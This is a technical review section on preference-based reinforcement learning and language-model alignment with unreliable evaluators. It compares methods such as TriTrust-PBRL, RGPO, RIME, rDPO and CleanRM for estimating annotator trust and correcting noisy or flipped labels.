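Having everyone label every pair is expensive. Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, present a method called TriTrust-PBRL (TTP) that can estimate reliability even if no two evaluators label the same pair. It adds one number per evaluator to the Bradley-Terry model, the trust $\alpha_k$:

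$$P_k(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha_k (R(A) - R(B))}}.$$

If clip A's reward is 2 points higher than clip B's, an evaluator with a trust of 1 prefers A with 88% probability. The probability is 50% with a trust of 0 and 12% with a trust of −1. An evaluator with positive trust errs mostly on pairs with similar rewards, like the stochastic teacher, while one with a fixed $C$ errs equally often on all pairs, like the mistaken teacher.

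TTP learns the reward model and the trust values at the same time. For a single label $y$, the derivative of the loss with respect to trust is

$$\left[P_k(A \succ B) - y\right]\left(R(A) - R(B)\right).$$

At a trust of 0 and a reward gap of 2, a label for A gives $(0.5 - 1) \times 2 = -1$, so the training step raises the evaluator's trust. A label for B lowers it by the same amount. An evaluator who usually agrees with the reward model gains trust, while the changes from a guesser's labels cancel out on average. Someone who usually disagrees gets negative trust, and TTP then treats their preference for B as evidence for A.

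Reversing the sign of every reward and every trust value leaves all predictions unchanged, so the labels fit both versions equally well. An agent trained on the wrong version would learn to do the opposite of the task. This is the same ambiguity as with the square root. TTP resolves it by starting with a reward of zero for every clip and equal trust for every evaluator. The first update therefore counts everyone's labels equally, and the majority determines the sign of the rewards.

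To stabilise training, TTP also rescales the trust values so that the largest has a magnitude of 1, and it gives evaluators with low trust an additional penalty when it updates the reward model. An evaluator with a ninth of the highest trust then has roughly 1/81 of the influence on that update, instead of 1/9.

Hosseini and colleagues first tested this on artificial data, with four simulated teachers who labelled separate sets of pairs. "Adversarial" teachers tended to prefer the worse clip. The table shows how often, over 200 runs, the learned reward pointed in the right direction, meaning that its correlation with the true reward was above 0.5.

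| Teachers | Large random initial rewards | Initial rewards of zero |
|---|---|---|
| 3 reliable, 1 guessing | 18% | 100% |
| 3 reliable, 1 adversarial | 36% | 100% |
| 1 reliable, 3 adversarial | 62.5% | 0% |

With initial rewards of zero, the majority always won, even when it was wrong. Hosseini and colleagues attribute the results in the other column to the arbitrary direction of the random initial rewards, which training then reinforces. This explains the unreliable results, but not why a reliable majority did so much worse than being right about half the time, as an arbitrary direction should be. Smaller random rewards, about the size a neural network normally starts with, still gave the right direction in at least 92% of runs with a reliable majority.

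They then tried all 66 possible mixtures of ten teachers. TTP found the right direction about 99% of the time when reliable teachers outnumbered adversarial ones, and about half the time when the numbers were equal. Guessers hardly affected this, so a "reliable majority" here means that reliable teachers outnumber adversarial ones, even if they make up less than half the group.

Hosseini and colleagues tested agents by adding TTP to PEBBLE, again with three reliable teachers and one adversarial one. On easy pairs, treating the four alike has the same effect as flipping a quarter of the labels. In Sweep-Into, where a robot arm has to push an object into a hole, agents trained with TTP succeeded about 85% of the time, compared with 100% for agents trained on the true reward and near zero for ordinary PEBBLE. RIME, a method for detecting bad labels without using teachers' identities, reached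 about half of TTP's success rate. In a running task, TTP reached a return of about 800, and the best other method trained on the labels reached 570. TTP's advantage was much smaller when a guesser replaced the adversary.

An adversary can be more useful than a guesser, because TTP can invert consistent errors. In a walking task with two reliable teachers, two guessers and one adversary, the agents' return after 500 labels was 533, compared with 263 when a third guesser replaced the adversary. The adversary helped in three of four such comparisons at 500 labels, but the difference had mostly disappeared by 3,000 labels.

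Hosseini and colleagues also compared TTP with a version that gives each teacher a fixed error rate, following a model that Dawid and Skene published in 1979. Agents trained with TTP reached a return of about 950, while those trained with the fixed-rate version levelled off at about 850 and later fell to 700. This comparison favours TTP because the simulated teachers made errors according to TTP's own formula. People who press the wrong key at a constant rate would fit the Dawid–Skene version better.

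The adversaries in the control tasks were also an easy case, since their labelling was the exact reverse of the reliable teachers'. Few real evaluators are likely to be wrong so consistently, unless they have misread the scale. When Hosseini and colleagues simulated a teacher who reversed their answers only some of the time, TTP gave that teacher little weight and did not invert their labels. The proof that the labels determine the rewards and trust values, up to sign, assumes that evaluators label some of the same comparisons. In the control tasks they had none in common, so TTP relied on the reward model to generalise from one teacher's clips to another's.

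### Weighting feedback by its results

When the task has its own score, a developer can also check whether agents improve after following someone's advice. *M³HF* (Wang, Zhang et al., 2025) does this in Overcooked, a game in which three agents prepare and deliver a salad. Training pauses up to five times for a person to watch the agents and comment in ordinary language. A language model turns each comment into an additional reward. For example, "the red chef needs to be responsible for getting the onion" becomes a reward for that chef moving closer to the onion.

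The method adds each new reward to a weighted sum of the game's reward and the rewards from earlier comments, whose weights shrink over time. After more training, it compares the agents' score on the original task with their score before the comment. If the score has risen, the method raises the new reward's weight by a fixed amount. Otherwise it lowers the weight, though never below zero.

In one of the harder kitchens, agents trained with the full method had an average return of 102.7, compared with 68.7 without the weight adjustment, though each average comes from only three runs. Wang and colleagues also prove that, under certain assumptions, bad comments can reduce performance only by a bounded amount, however many there are. In their test of poor feedback, agents did only slightly worse than agents trained without any. But their example comment falsely praised the agents and said there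 was nothing to improve. A comment that sent all three agents to the wrong ingredient would have been a harder test.

This method uses the task's own score as the standard, so it can detect a mistake that every evaluator makes. However, it rates comments rather than evaluators, and it may attribute a change to a comment when the change would have happened anyway.

### Choosing whom to ask

A developer who can estimate reliability during training can use the estimates to decide who should answer the next question. Daniels-Koch and Freedman (2022), in *The Expertise Problem*, point out that a single number per person may not be enough for this, because the same person can be an expert on one part of a task and a novice on another. A chess player might judge openings well and endgames badly. A method that averaged the two into one trust value would give the player too little weight on openings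 and too much on endgames.

*Active teacher selection for reward learning* (2023) tests whether choosing which teacher to ask improves results in a conference recommendation task. At each step, the algorithm either acts or asks a teacher for a comparison. It consistently received more reward when it could choose the teacher than when it had to ask one at random. With random teachers, it usually failed to find the option with the highest expected reward.

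The most accurate teacher isn't always the best one to ask. *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers* (2023) selects questions by the expected usefulness of the answer, and models teachers with the same kind of formula as the stochastic teacher, where $\beta$ sets how sensitive a person is to a difference in reward. The information that one label gives about a reward gap $\Delta$ is $\beta^2 P(1-P)$, where $P$ is the probability of preferring the better clip. For a gap of 0.5, a teacher with $\beta = 1$ gives nearly four times as much information as one with $\beta = 0.5$. For a gap of 4, the less sensitive teacher gives about 50% more, because the more sensitive teacher almost always prefers the better clip and their label therefore gives little information about the size of the gap.

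Learning also depends on which questions evaluators are asked. Erskine, Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez (2025), in *Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement Learning*, extended Advise by asking for feedback only on the actions whose value the agent is least sure of. They also estimated a probability distribution for each person's $C$, which shows how uncertain the estimate is after a few verdicts. In preliminary tests with simulated feedback, agents learned faster in most tasks. *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) chooses both the conversation and the person to judge it, and estimates rewards more accurately than methods that choose only one.

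### Annotator reliability in language-model training

Only a few public language-model datasets contain several people's labels for the same pair of answers. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) uses such labels to estimate each annotator's reliability. Its method, Reliability-Guided Preference Optimization (RGPO), assumes that each pair has a true label (A is better, B is better, or a tie) and gives each annotator a table of nine probabilities, one for each combination of true label and given label. The table can represent an annotator's habits, such as calling a tie whenever the choice is difficult, as well as their accuracy.

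Expectation-maximisation then alternates between estimating the true labels from the tables and the tables from the estimated labels. Suppose the three true labels are equally likely. One annotator gives the true label 80% of the time and two others do so 40% of the time, with their errors split evenly between the remaining labels. If the first chooses A and the others choose B, the relative probabilities are

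$$A: 0.8 \times 0.3^2 = 0.072, \quad \text{tie}: 0.1 \times 0.3^2 = 0.009, \quad B: 0.1 \times 0.4^2 = 0.016.$$

A therefore has a probability of 74%, although it lost the vote two to one.

An annotator's reliability $q_j$ is the average probability that they give the true label. RGPO uses these values again to measure how far the annotators of a pair agree. It ignores ties, weights the remaining votes by reliability, and calculates their entropy $H$, which is 0 for a unanimous vote and 1 for an even split. The pair's weight in training is

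$$\tilde s = \tfrac12\left[\tanh\left(\frac{1-H}{\lambda}\right) + 1\right].$$

With the default $\lambda = 1$ and equally reliable annotators, a 5–0 vote gets a weight of 0.88, a 4–1 vote 0.64 and a 3–2 vote 0.51. In the example with three annotators, the votes for A and B have equal total reliability, so the pair gets a weight of 0.50, which is still more than half the weight of a unanimous 5–0 vote.

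Huang and colleagues combined RGPO with direct preference optimisation (DPO) and two related methods, SimPO and IPO. DPO trains a language model on preference labels without a separate reward model. They used two datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, and two models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. The table gives win rates without and with RGPO against an older version of GPT-4 on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult prompts.

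| Data and method | Llama 3 | Qwen 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 36.9% | 74.4% |
| MultiPref, DPO | 43.7% → 46.6% | 78.2% → 77.1% |
| MultiPref, SimPO | 36.1% → 37.6% | 82.8% → 85.2% |
| MultiPref, IPO | 51.9% → 53.1% | 81.3% → 80.9% |
| HelpSteer2, DPO | 35.0% → 36.7% | 74.8% → 76.9% |
| HelpSteer2, SimPO | 6.1% → 26.1% | 56.7% → 64.9% |
| HelpSteer2, IPO | 40.0% → 41.8% | 76.4% → 78.5% |

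RGPO helped in ten of the twelve cases, usually by one to three points. The two largest gains came where ordinary training had made the model much worse, and in both cases RGPO still left the model worse than it was before any preference training. Huang and colleagues list only one random seed, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance in training.

It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from knowing which evaluators are reliable. RGPO drops pairs that it classifies as ties. On MultiPref, these were 29% of pairs, compared with 12% for an equal vote, which left about 7,400 training pairs instead of 9,200. Removing disputed pairs may help even if the reliability estimates are poor.

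Huang and colleagues compared RGPO with a filter that removed labels whose annotators said they were unsure. Llama 3 trained with DPO had a win rate of 45.2% with this filter and 46.6% with RGPO. But the filter removed only 4% of the labels, so it was much milder than RGPO. A better control would drop as many pairs as RGPO does, choosing those where the equally weighted vote was closest. Another reason for doubt is that HelpSteer2 doesn't identify its annotators. Huang and colleagues used each label's position in the data in place of the annotator's identity, but the labels in one position may come from different people.

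Reliability estimates for individuals can also be poor when data are scarce. Most of MultiPref's 227 annotators have scores between 0.5 and 0.8, and Huang and colleagues found that the very low scores mainly belonged to people who had labelled few pairs. Even if the true labels were known, an accuracy estimate based on ten labels from someone who is right 65% of the time would have a standard error of 15 percentage points. A developer who dismissed the lowest scorers would mostly be dismissing people for having done little work so far.

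### When most evaluators share a mistake

Methods that estimate reliability from agreement can rate evaluators as more reliable for making the same mistake as most of the others. Suppose ten evaluators are each right on 80% of ordinary pairs, but one pair in five is misleading because the faster agent is worse. On the misleading pairs, seven evaluators choose the faster agent 90% of the time, and the other three choose the better agent 90% of the time.

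The seven evaluators are right on 66% of all pairs and the other three on 82%. But the consensus wrongly favours the fast agent on the misleading pairs, so a method that judges evaluators by how often they agree with the consensus estimates roughly 82% for the seven and 66% for the three. If it then weights votes by the log odds of being right, as Advise does, each of the seven gets 2.3 times the weight of each of the three. Compared with an equal vote, this raises the average label in favour of the worse agent on a misleading pair from 0.66 to 0.77 and nearly doubles the corresponding reward gap.

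A few check pairs, whose correct answers are known, can show whether the learned reward is reversed overall. If the learned reward is right on 90% of pairs and its reverse on 10%, choosing whichever one agrees with most of five check pairs picks the right one 99% of the time. Hosseini and colleagues suggest using such an outside reference in future work. Mistakes that affect only some kinds of cases are harder to find. In the example, all ten evaluators would do equally well on check pairs taken from ordinary cases, so the developer would have to include misleading cases, and to do that they must already suspect what people get wrong.

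Yamagata and colleagues' method and M³HF have the advantage of using a task score, which avoids this problem. Find Treasure has such a score, but many questions to a chatbot have no comparable measure.

### Disagreement that is not error

An evaluator can also disagree with the majority because their preferences differ. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) examines 100 disagreements from each of two datasets of language-model preferences and groups them by cause. People disagreed about answer length, formatting, matters of taste, and whether and how the model should refuse a request. Someone who consistently prefers short answers isn't making a mistake, but if most annotators prefer long ones, a method based on agreement will give that person a low reliability score. That score also reduces their influence on factual questions, which they may judge very well.

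Huang and colleagues reply that the "true" label in RGPO is a statistical summary of conflicting opinions and need not be the only correct answer. That description is reasonable, but whose opinions count still depends on how far they are from that summary.

Negative weights make the problem worse. The work that introduced the spectral meta-learner used "cartel" for a small group that tries to steer the result away from the truth. Chhan and colleagues redefine it as any minority whose feedback consistently differs from the majority's, because no one can tell from the labels alone whether such a group is malicious or has other goals. They simulated 15 users judging a one-legged robot; 11 wanted it to run forward and 4 wanted it to jump high. Early in training, when the robot tended to do one or the other, the four had mostly negative weights, so a weighted vote would have counted their preference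 for a high jump as a vote against it.

Chhan and colleagues propose using the weights to find such groups instead of overruling them. With 150 simulated users, 40 of them in the minority, a standard clustering method separated the two groups by their weights without being given the number of groups. Voting separately within each group then produced labels that matched the group's goal, with an error rate of about 1% for the minority and 0% for the majority. A developer could use these labels to train one reward model per group.

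The clustering could distinguish the two groups only while the clips forced a choice between running and jumping. After 100,000 training steps, the robot's better attempts did both, so the two groups preferred the same clips and the clustering found a single group. A developer who looked for minorities only at that stage would conclude that everyone wanted the same thing, although the two groups could disagree again if the robot had to give up some speed to jump higher.

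## Finding and correcting bad labels without knowing who gave them

Many datasets don't record who gave each label, so a developer can't estimate how reliable each evaluator is. The developer can still look for individual labels that seem wrong and drop or reverse them, or change the training loss to allow for errors. Both approaches need other evidence about the right answer, which usually comes from the reward model that the developer is training on the same labels.

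### Keep, drop or flip

Neural networks tend to learn the general pattern in their data before they memorise the exceptions. If a partly trained reward model finds a label very unlikely, the label is therefore more likely than most to be a mistake. Cheng, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *RIME*, use this to sort labels while an agent trains with PEBBLE. For a label that names a winner, their method, RIME, calculates

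$$D = -\ln P(\text{the clip the evaluator preferred}),$$

where $P$ is the reward model's prediction. This is the label's ordinary cross-entropy loss. It is 0.11 if the model gives the evaluator's choice a 90% chance, 2.30 at 10% and 6.91 at 0.1%. RIME keeps a label if $D$ is below a lower threshold, and reverses it if $D$ is above $3\ln 10$, or 6.91. It drops the labels in between.

The lower threshold comes from a short argument. Suppose no correct label has a loss above $\rho$. The model then gives the better clip a probability of at least $e^{-\rho}$, so a wrong label on the same pair has a probability of at most $1 - e^{-\rho}$ and a loss of at least

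$$-\ln(1 - e^{-\rho}) \approx -\ln\rho + \frac{\rho}{2}.$$

If $\rho$ is 0.3, every wrong label has a loss of at least 1.35, so RIME could safely drop anything above that. Nobody knows the true $\rho$, and RIME substitutes the largest loss among the labels it used in the previous update. It also adds a tolerance, because the agent keeps reaching new behaviour on which even correct labels look surprising:

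$$\tau_{\text{lower}} = -\ln\rho + \frac{\rho}{2} + \beta_t s.$$

Here $s$ is the standard deviation of $D$, and $\beta_t$ falls from 3 to 1 during training, so the filter becomes stricter.

With 30% of labels flipped, the threshold settled at 0.972 on Walker, a two-legged walking task, and at 0.711 on Button-press, a robot-arm task. At these thresholds, RIME kept a label only if the reward model gave the evaluator's choice at least a 38% chance on Walker and 49% on Button-press. By then, RIME was dropping nearly all the Button-press labels that contradicted the reward model, so labels could do little to correct it.

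An untrained reward model would separate good labels from bad ones no better than chance, so before the first labels arrive, RIME trains the model to predict the bonus that PEBBLE gives the agent for reaching unfamiliar states. Cheng and colleagues call this a warm start.

### Results at each error rate

The next table compares RIME with ordinary PEBBLE when both had the same number of labels, all from a simulated teacher that makes mistakes. Results are returns for Walker and Quadruped and success rates for the robot-arm tasks, each averaged over five runs.

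| Task and labels | Method | 10% wrong | 20% wrong | 30% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, 500 | PEBBLE | 749 | 490 | 230 |
| | RIME | 909 | 806 | 493 |
| Quadruped, 2,000 | PEBBLE | 292 | 171 | 125 |
| | RIME | 484 | 400 | 117 |
| Button-press, 10,000 | PEBBLE | 93.1% | 21.6% | 17.8% |
| | RIME | 99.9% | 92.2% | 38.8% |
| Hammer, 20,000 | PEBBLE | 36.6% | 20.0% | 15.7% |
| | RIME | 46.5% | 41.2% | 1.8% |

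RIME did better on average in every task when 10% or 20% of the labels were wrong. At 30%, it lost its advantage on Quadruped and Hammer. More labels helped. With twice as many labels and 30% of them wrong, RIME reached 301 on Quadruped and 80.0% on Button-press, while PEBBLE reached 165 and 22.0%.

More labels helped much less at higher error rates. On Walker with 45% of labels wrong, RIME's return was 164 with 1,000 labels and 313 with 10,000. With 50% wrong, labels carry no information, yet agents still achieved a return of 217 with 10,000 labels, so a return of around 200 is weak evidence that an agent learned anything from its teacher.

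Cheng and colleagues also removed parts of the method to see which mattered. On Button-press with 30% wrong labels, the success rate fell from 80.0% to 35.1% without the lower threshold, to 51.4% without flipping, and to 64.7% without the warm start. On Walker, removing the warm start hurt most, reducing the return from 741 to 457. A much simpler filter that drops the labels with the highest loss, up to 30% of all labels, reached 74.1% on Button-press and 572 on Walker. That limit happened to match the true error rate, which a developer wouldn't normally know.

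A filter that relies on one reward model can reinforce its own mistakes, because each wrong decision affects the model that makes the next one. *TREND* (2025) trains three reward models and has each learn from pairs that another selected for their low loss. RIME also uses three networks, but combines their predictions. Exchanging pairs, as TREND does, should help when the models make different mistakes, but not when they have all learned the same wrong pattern. TREND can also use expert demonstrations, which provide evidence that doesn't come from the labels. According to *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, TREND withstood error rates of up to 40% but needed demonstrations to do so.

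### When the reward model learns the mistake

Suppose an evaluator wrongly prefers a fast agent to a more thorough one 80% of the time. A reward model can easily learn this preference and predict an 80% chance that the evaluator will choose the fast agent. A wrong label then has a loss of 0.22 and passes RIME's filter. A correct label has a loss of 1.61, which is above both thresholds RIME settled on, so RIME would drop it and keep only labels that favour speed. If training on those labels pushed the prediction above 99.9%, RIME would start to reverse the evaluator's correct labels.

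The feature-dependent noise study tested RIME on label errors that follow patterns. It used three movement tasks and three robot-arm tasks, with 10% to 40% of labels wrong. The table shows RIME's average return on the movement tasks with 30% of labels wrong.

| Noise type | Pairs with flipped labels | Walker | Cheetah | Quadruped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | Random pairs | 363 | 473 | 313 |
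| Distance | Similar clips | 517 | 381 | 214 |
| Encoded distance | Clips that a neural network encodes similarly | 663 | 369 | 230 |
| Magnitude | Clips with very different joint forces | 625 | 440 | 216 |
| Margin | Clips with close predicted rewards | 498 | 182 | 195 |
| Distance hybrid | Distance and margin combined | 369 | 295 | 156 |
| Encoded hybrid | Encoded distance and margin combined | 267 | 433 | 150 |
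| Magnitude hybrid | Magnitude and margin combined | 338 | 403 | 130 |
| Adversarial | Clips whose wrong label best fits the prediction | 550 | 408 | 85 |

All eight error patterns did more harm than random flips on Cheetah and Quadruped, but only two did on Walker. Across the three tasks, patterned errors gave lower returns than random flips in 20 of 24 comparisons at a 10% error rate, 11 at 20%, 18 at 30% and 16 at 40%. On the robot-arm tasks, they gave lower returns in all 15 comparisons at 10%.

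Many of the individual differences could be due to chance. Each average comes from only five runs, and with a typical standard deviation of 150, two averages can differ by 190 points through luck. The study also tested several weightings of the two parts of the magnitude hybrid and picked one for each task and error rate, which may exaggerate how harmful that pattern is.

RIME failed most clearly on Cheetah with margin errors. At a 40% error rate, the return was 2, compared with 309 for random flips. This may be because the filter keeps margin errors almost every time. When two clips have nearly equal predicted rewards, either label has a loss of about $\ln 2$, or 0.69, which is below the thresholds at which RIME settled in Cheng and colleagues' tests. But the study measured only returns, not how many wrong labels RIME kept, so this explanation is untested. Real evaluators also can't see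 the reward model's predictions, so they would make errors in this pattern only if the pairs they were unsure about happened to be the ones with nearly equal predicted rewards.

Errors that are hard to detect are not always harmful. The adversarial pattern targets RIME's filter, yet on Walker it did less damage than random flips. Wrong labels on similar clips were also fairly harmless there. The study's explanation is that similar clips usually have similar rewards, so mislabeling them does little harm.

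It also compared RIME with PEBBLE and two PEBBLE variants, none of which filters labels, and reports that RIME was not the best of the four in 94% of cases on Cheetah, 63% on Walker and 56% on Quadruped. RIME does better in the final returns the paper lists. With patterned errors, it had the highest return in 4 of 28 cases on Cheetah, 15 of 28 on Walker and 20 of 28 on Quadruped. If the four methods were equally good, each would come first in about seven of the 28 cases. So filtering seems to have helped on Walker and Quadruped, even against errors it wasn't designed for, but not on Cheetah.

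On Walker, dropping the pairs most likely to be affected by similarity errors consistently outperformed RIME when the error rate was known. But this method requires the developer to know both what kind of mistake people make and how often.

### A loss that is right on average

Another approach keeps every label and corrects the loss for the errors. Suppose evaluators flip labels at a known rate $\varepsilon$. Let $\ell_A$ be the ordinary loss for a label in favour of answer A, and $\ell_B$ the loss for a label in favour of B. The aim is to find corrected losses $c_A$ and $c_B$ whose average equals the loss for the true label. If A is truly preferred, the label favours A with probability $1-\varepsilon$. If B is, it favours A with probability $\varepsilon$. The corrected losses must therefore satisfy

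$$(1-\varepsilon)c_A + \varepsilon c_B = \ell_A, \qquad \varepsilon c_A + (1-\varepsilon)c_B = \ell_B.$$

Solving these gives

$$c_A = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\ell_A - \varepsilon\,\ell_B}{1-2\varepsilon}, \qquad c_B = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\ell_B - \varepsilon\,\ell_A}{1-2\varepsilon}.$$

If the model scores A one point above B, then $\ell_A$ is 0.31 and $\ell_B$ is 1.31. With a flip rate of 20%, $c_A$ is −0.02 and $c_B$ is 1.65. If A is truly better, the average is $0.8 \times (-0.02) + 0.2 \times 1.65 = 0.31$, the same loss that a correct label would give.

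The loss for any one label is still far from this average. Because $\ell_B - \ell_A$ equals the reward gap $\Delta$, the variance is

$$\frac{\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\,\Delta^2}{(1-2\varepsilon)^2}.$$

When the reward model scores the better response 1 point above the other, the variance of the corrected loss for a single comparison is 0.14 if 10% of labels are flipped, 0.44 at 20%, 6 at 40% and about 25 at 45%. At 45%, the standard deviation is about 5, while the loss being estimated is 0.31. The correction divides by one minus twice the flip rate, which is zero at 50%, so no correction exists at that rate.

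*Provably Robust DPO* (2024) applies this correction to DPO, which defines an answer's reward as a constant times the logarithm of how much more likely training has made that answer. The corrected method, rDPO, had higher win rates than both DPO and cDPO, which softens the labels. This result held for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. The paper also proves a bound on how far the trained model can fall short of the best one.

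The correction has a weakness when each pair has only one label, as in most language-model datasets. As the gap between A and B grows, $c_A$ falls without limit. Wrong labels on the same pair would stop this, but there may be none. The model then has to learn from similar pairs where to stop widening the gap.

### A different flip rate for each label

A single flip rate treats an easy comparison and a difficult one alike. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, estimate a separate rate $\varepsilon_x$ for each pair. Their loss is

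$$-\ln\left[(1-\varepsilon_x)p + \varepsilon_x(1-p)\right],$$

where $p$ is the predicted probability that the labelled winner is truly better. This is the earlier flip-rate formula with a rate that varies. A logistic model predicts the rate from the answers' lengths, how probable the language model finds them, and their implicit rewards. Training alternates between this model and the language model.

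Compared with ordinary DPO, the loss multiplies a label's effect on training by

$$\frac{(1-2\varepsilon_x)p}{(1-2\varepsilon_x)p + \varepsilon_x}.$$

With a flip rate of 20%, the factor is 0.73 if $p$ is 0.9 and 0.03 if $p$ is 0.01, so a label that strongly contradicts the model has little effect. At a flip rate of 50% the factor is zero, and above that it can turn negative, which reverses the label. The loss can therefore keep, ignore or flip labels much as RIME does, but with a weight that varies continuously.

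Xu and colleagues trained Pythia-1B, a small language model, on two datasets with injected errors. The table shows how often each model ranked the better answer first on clean test pairs.

| Dataset | Method | No added flips | 20% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | DPO | 68.2% | 58.6% | 51.9% |
| | rDPO | 70.1% | 61.7% | 47.7% |
| | Varying flip rate | 73.1% | 69.8% | 70.8% |
| HH_Golden | DPO | 98.9% | 83.5% | 58.6% |
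| | rDPO | 96.8% | 87.8% | 56.8% |
| | Varying flip rate | 99.6% | 98.1% | 98.8% |

At 40%, rDPO did worse than no correction. This may be because of high variance, or because the injected errors did not occur at the uniform rate that rDPO assumes.

The new method's accuracy barely changed between 20% and 40%, which is less surprising given how Xu and colleagues made the errors. They used another logistic model of the same kind of features and flipped every label to which it gave a flip probability above 80%. A method that finds such a rule can reverse the affected labels and lose almost nothing. They made the task harder by letting their estimator see only the answers' lengths, but real mistakes are unlikely to follow such a clean rule.

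The gains were also smaller when measured on the answers the models wrote. On UltraFeedback with 40% of labels flipped, Pythia's win rate against its starting version was 69.8%, compared with 67.3% for the best other method. Larger models gained more. Llama 3.1 8B's win rate was 68.5%, compared with 56.1% for the best alternatives, and Mistral 7B's was 59.0%, compared with 45.0%. Without added flips, the method matched DPO's win rate for Pythia on UltraFeedback.

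### Adding a few clean labels

It is generally impossible to tell from noisy labels alone how often they are wrong. If 74% of labels favour A, the true share favouring A could be 74% with no errors, or 90% with 20% of labels flipped. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) use a small set of clean labels to tell such cases apart in *CleanRM*. They work with ratings, such as likes, that mark a single answer as good (1) or bad (0), and estimate two error rates for each answer: $\mu$, the chance that a good answer gets a 0, and $\nu$, the chance that a bad one gets a 1.

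From these rates, CleanRM turns each observed label $r$ into an estimate of the true one,

$$\hat r = \frac{r - \nu}{1 - \mu - \nu}.$$

With both error rates at 20%, a label of 1 becomes 1.33 and a label of 0 becomes −0.33, so the corrected labels average 1 for good answers and 0 for bad ones. CleanRM then adjusts the error rates until the corrected labels resemble the clean ones on similar answers. It measures the mismatch by optimal transport, the smallest total change needed to turn one set of labelled answers into the other. It then trains the reward model with the corrected loss from rDPO, extended to two error rates that vary by answer.

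Pan and colleagues kept 5% of the training labels clean and corrupted the rest at rates that differed between answers. They report $R^2$, which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average.

| Training method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | −0.187 | 0.383 | 0.652 |
| CleanRM with a single error rate | 0.100 | 0.423 | 0.689 |
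| TrainRef, the best other method | 0.291 | 0.470 | 0.771 |
| CleanRM | 0.343 | 0.483 | 0.803 |

The varying error rates account for much of the gain. CleanRM also had the lowest squared error, but some methods had lower average absolute errors on all three datasets. When Pan and colleagues used the reward models to train Qwen3-8B, its score on the safety test HarmBench was 0.665 without correction, 0.749 with TrainRef and 0.794 with CleanRM.

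The main comparison doesn't include a reward model trained only on the clean 5%, so it is hard to tell how much the noisy labels added. The clean labels were also an ideal sample, since they came from the same data as the others and were correct by definition. A real developer would have to get clean labels from people, perhaps experts, who may share the crowd's mistakes. CleanRM also doesn't handle comparisons between two answers, which Pan and colleagues leave to future work.

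### Error rates and real evaluators

All these methods have better evidence for robustness to injected errors than for robustness to different people. If evaluators differed only in how often they flipped labels at random, we could use the results for injected errors to calculate how a method would perform across evaluators. Suppose a third of evaluators get 10% of labels wrong, a third 20% and a third 30%, and each evaluator's agent achieves the average success rate for that error rate. On Button-press, one third of the evaluators would then have an agent that succeeds at least 90% of the time with PEBBLE, and two thirds would with RIME.

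People's errors probably don't work like this. Cheng and colleagues asked five students with no background in robotics to teach a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips. Each student gave 100 labels per method without knowing which method a pair came from. Nearly 40% of the labels contradicted an expert's reward formula, yet RIME produced agents that could do several backflips in a row and clearly beat PEBBLE. With 40% of labels flipped at random, RIME failed on Cheetah even with 10,000 labels. The tasks differ, but the students' labels seem to have been more useful than their error rate suggests. The students may have erred mostly on pairs that were close in quality, or disagreed with the expert about what a good backflip looks like.

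Tests with AI evaluators gave similar results. In the feature-dependent noise study, a small vision-language model compared pictures of CartPole, a game in which the agent balances a pole on a cart. The model got 45.8% of comparisons wrong, mostly when the pictures were similar. The agent ended with a return of −201, compared with −2,237 when labels were flipped at random at the same rate.

An error rate can also make an evaluator look better than they are. RIME would find many of the mistakes of someone who presses the wrong key 20% of the time. But if someone has a consistent bias that causes errors on 10% of pairs, RIME could mistake those errors for correct labels. Repeating Cheng and colleagues' experiment with more people could test this, since it trained separate agents for each student.
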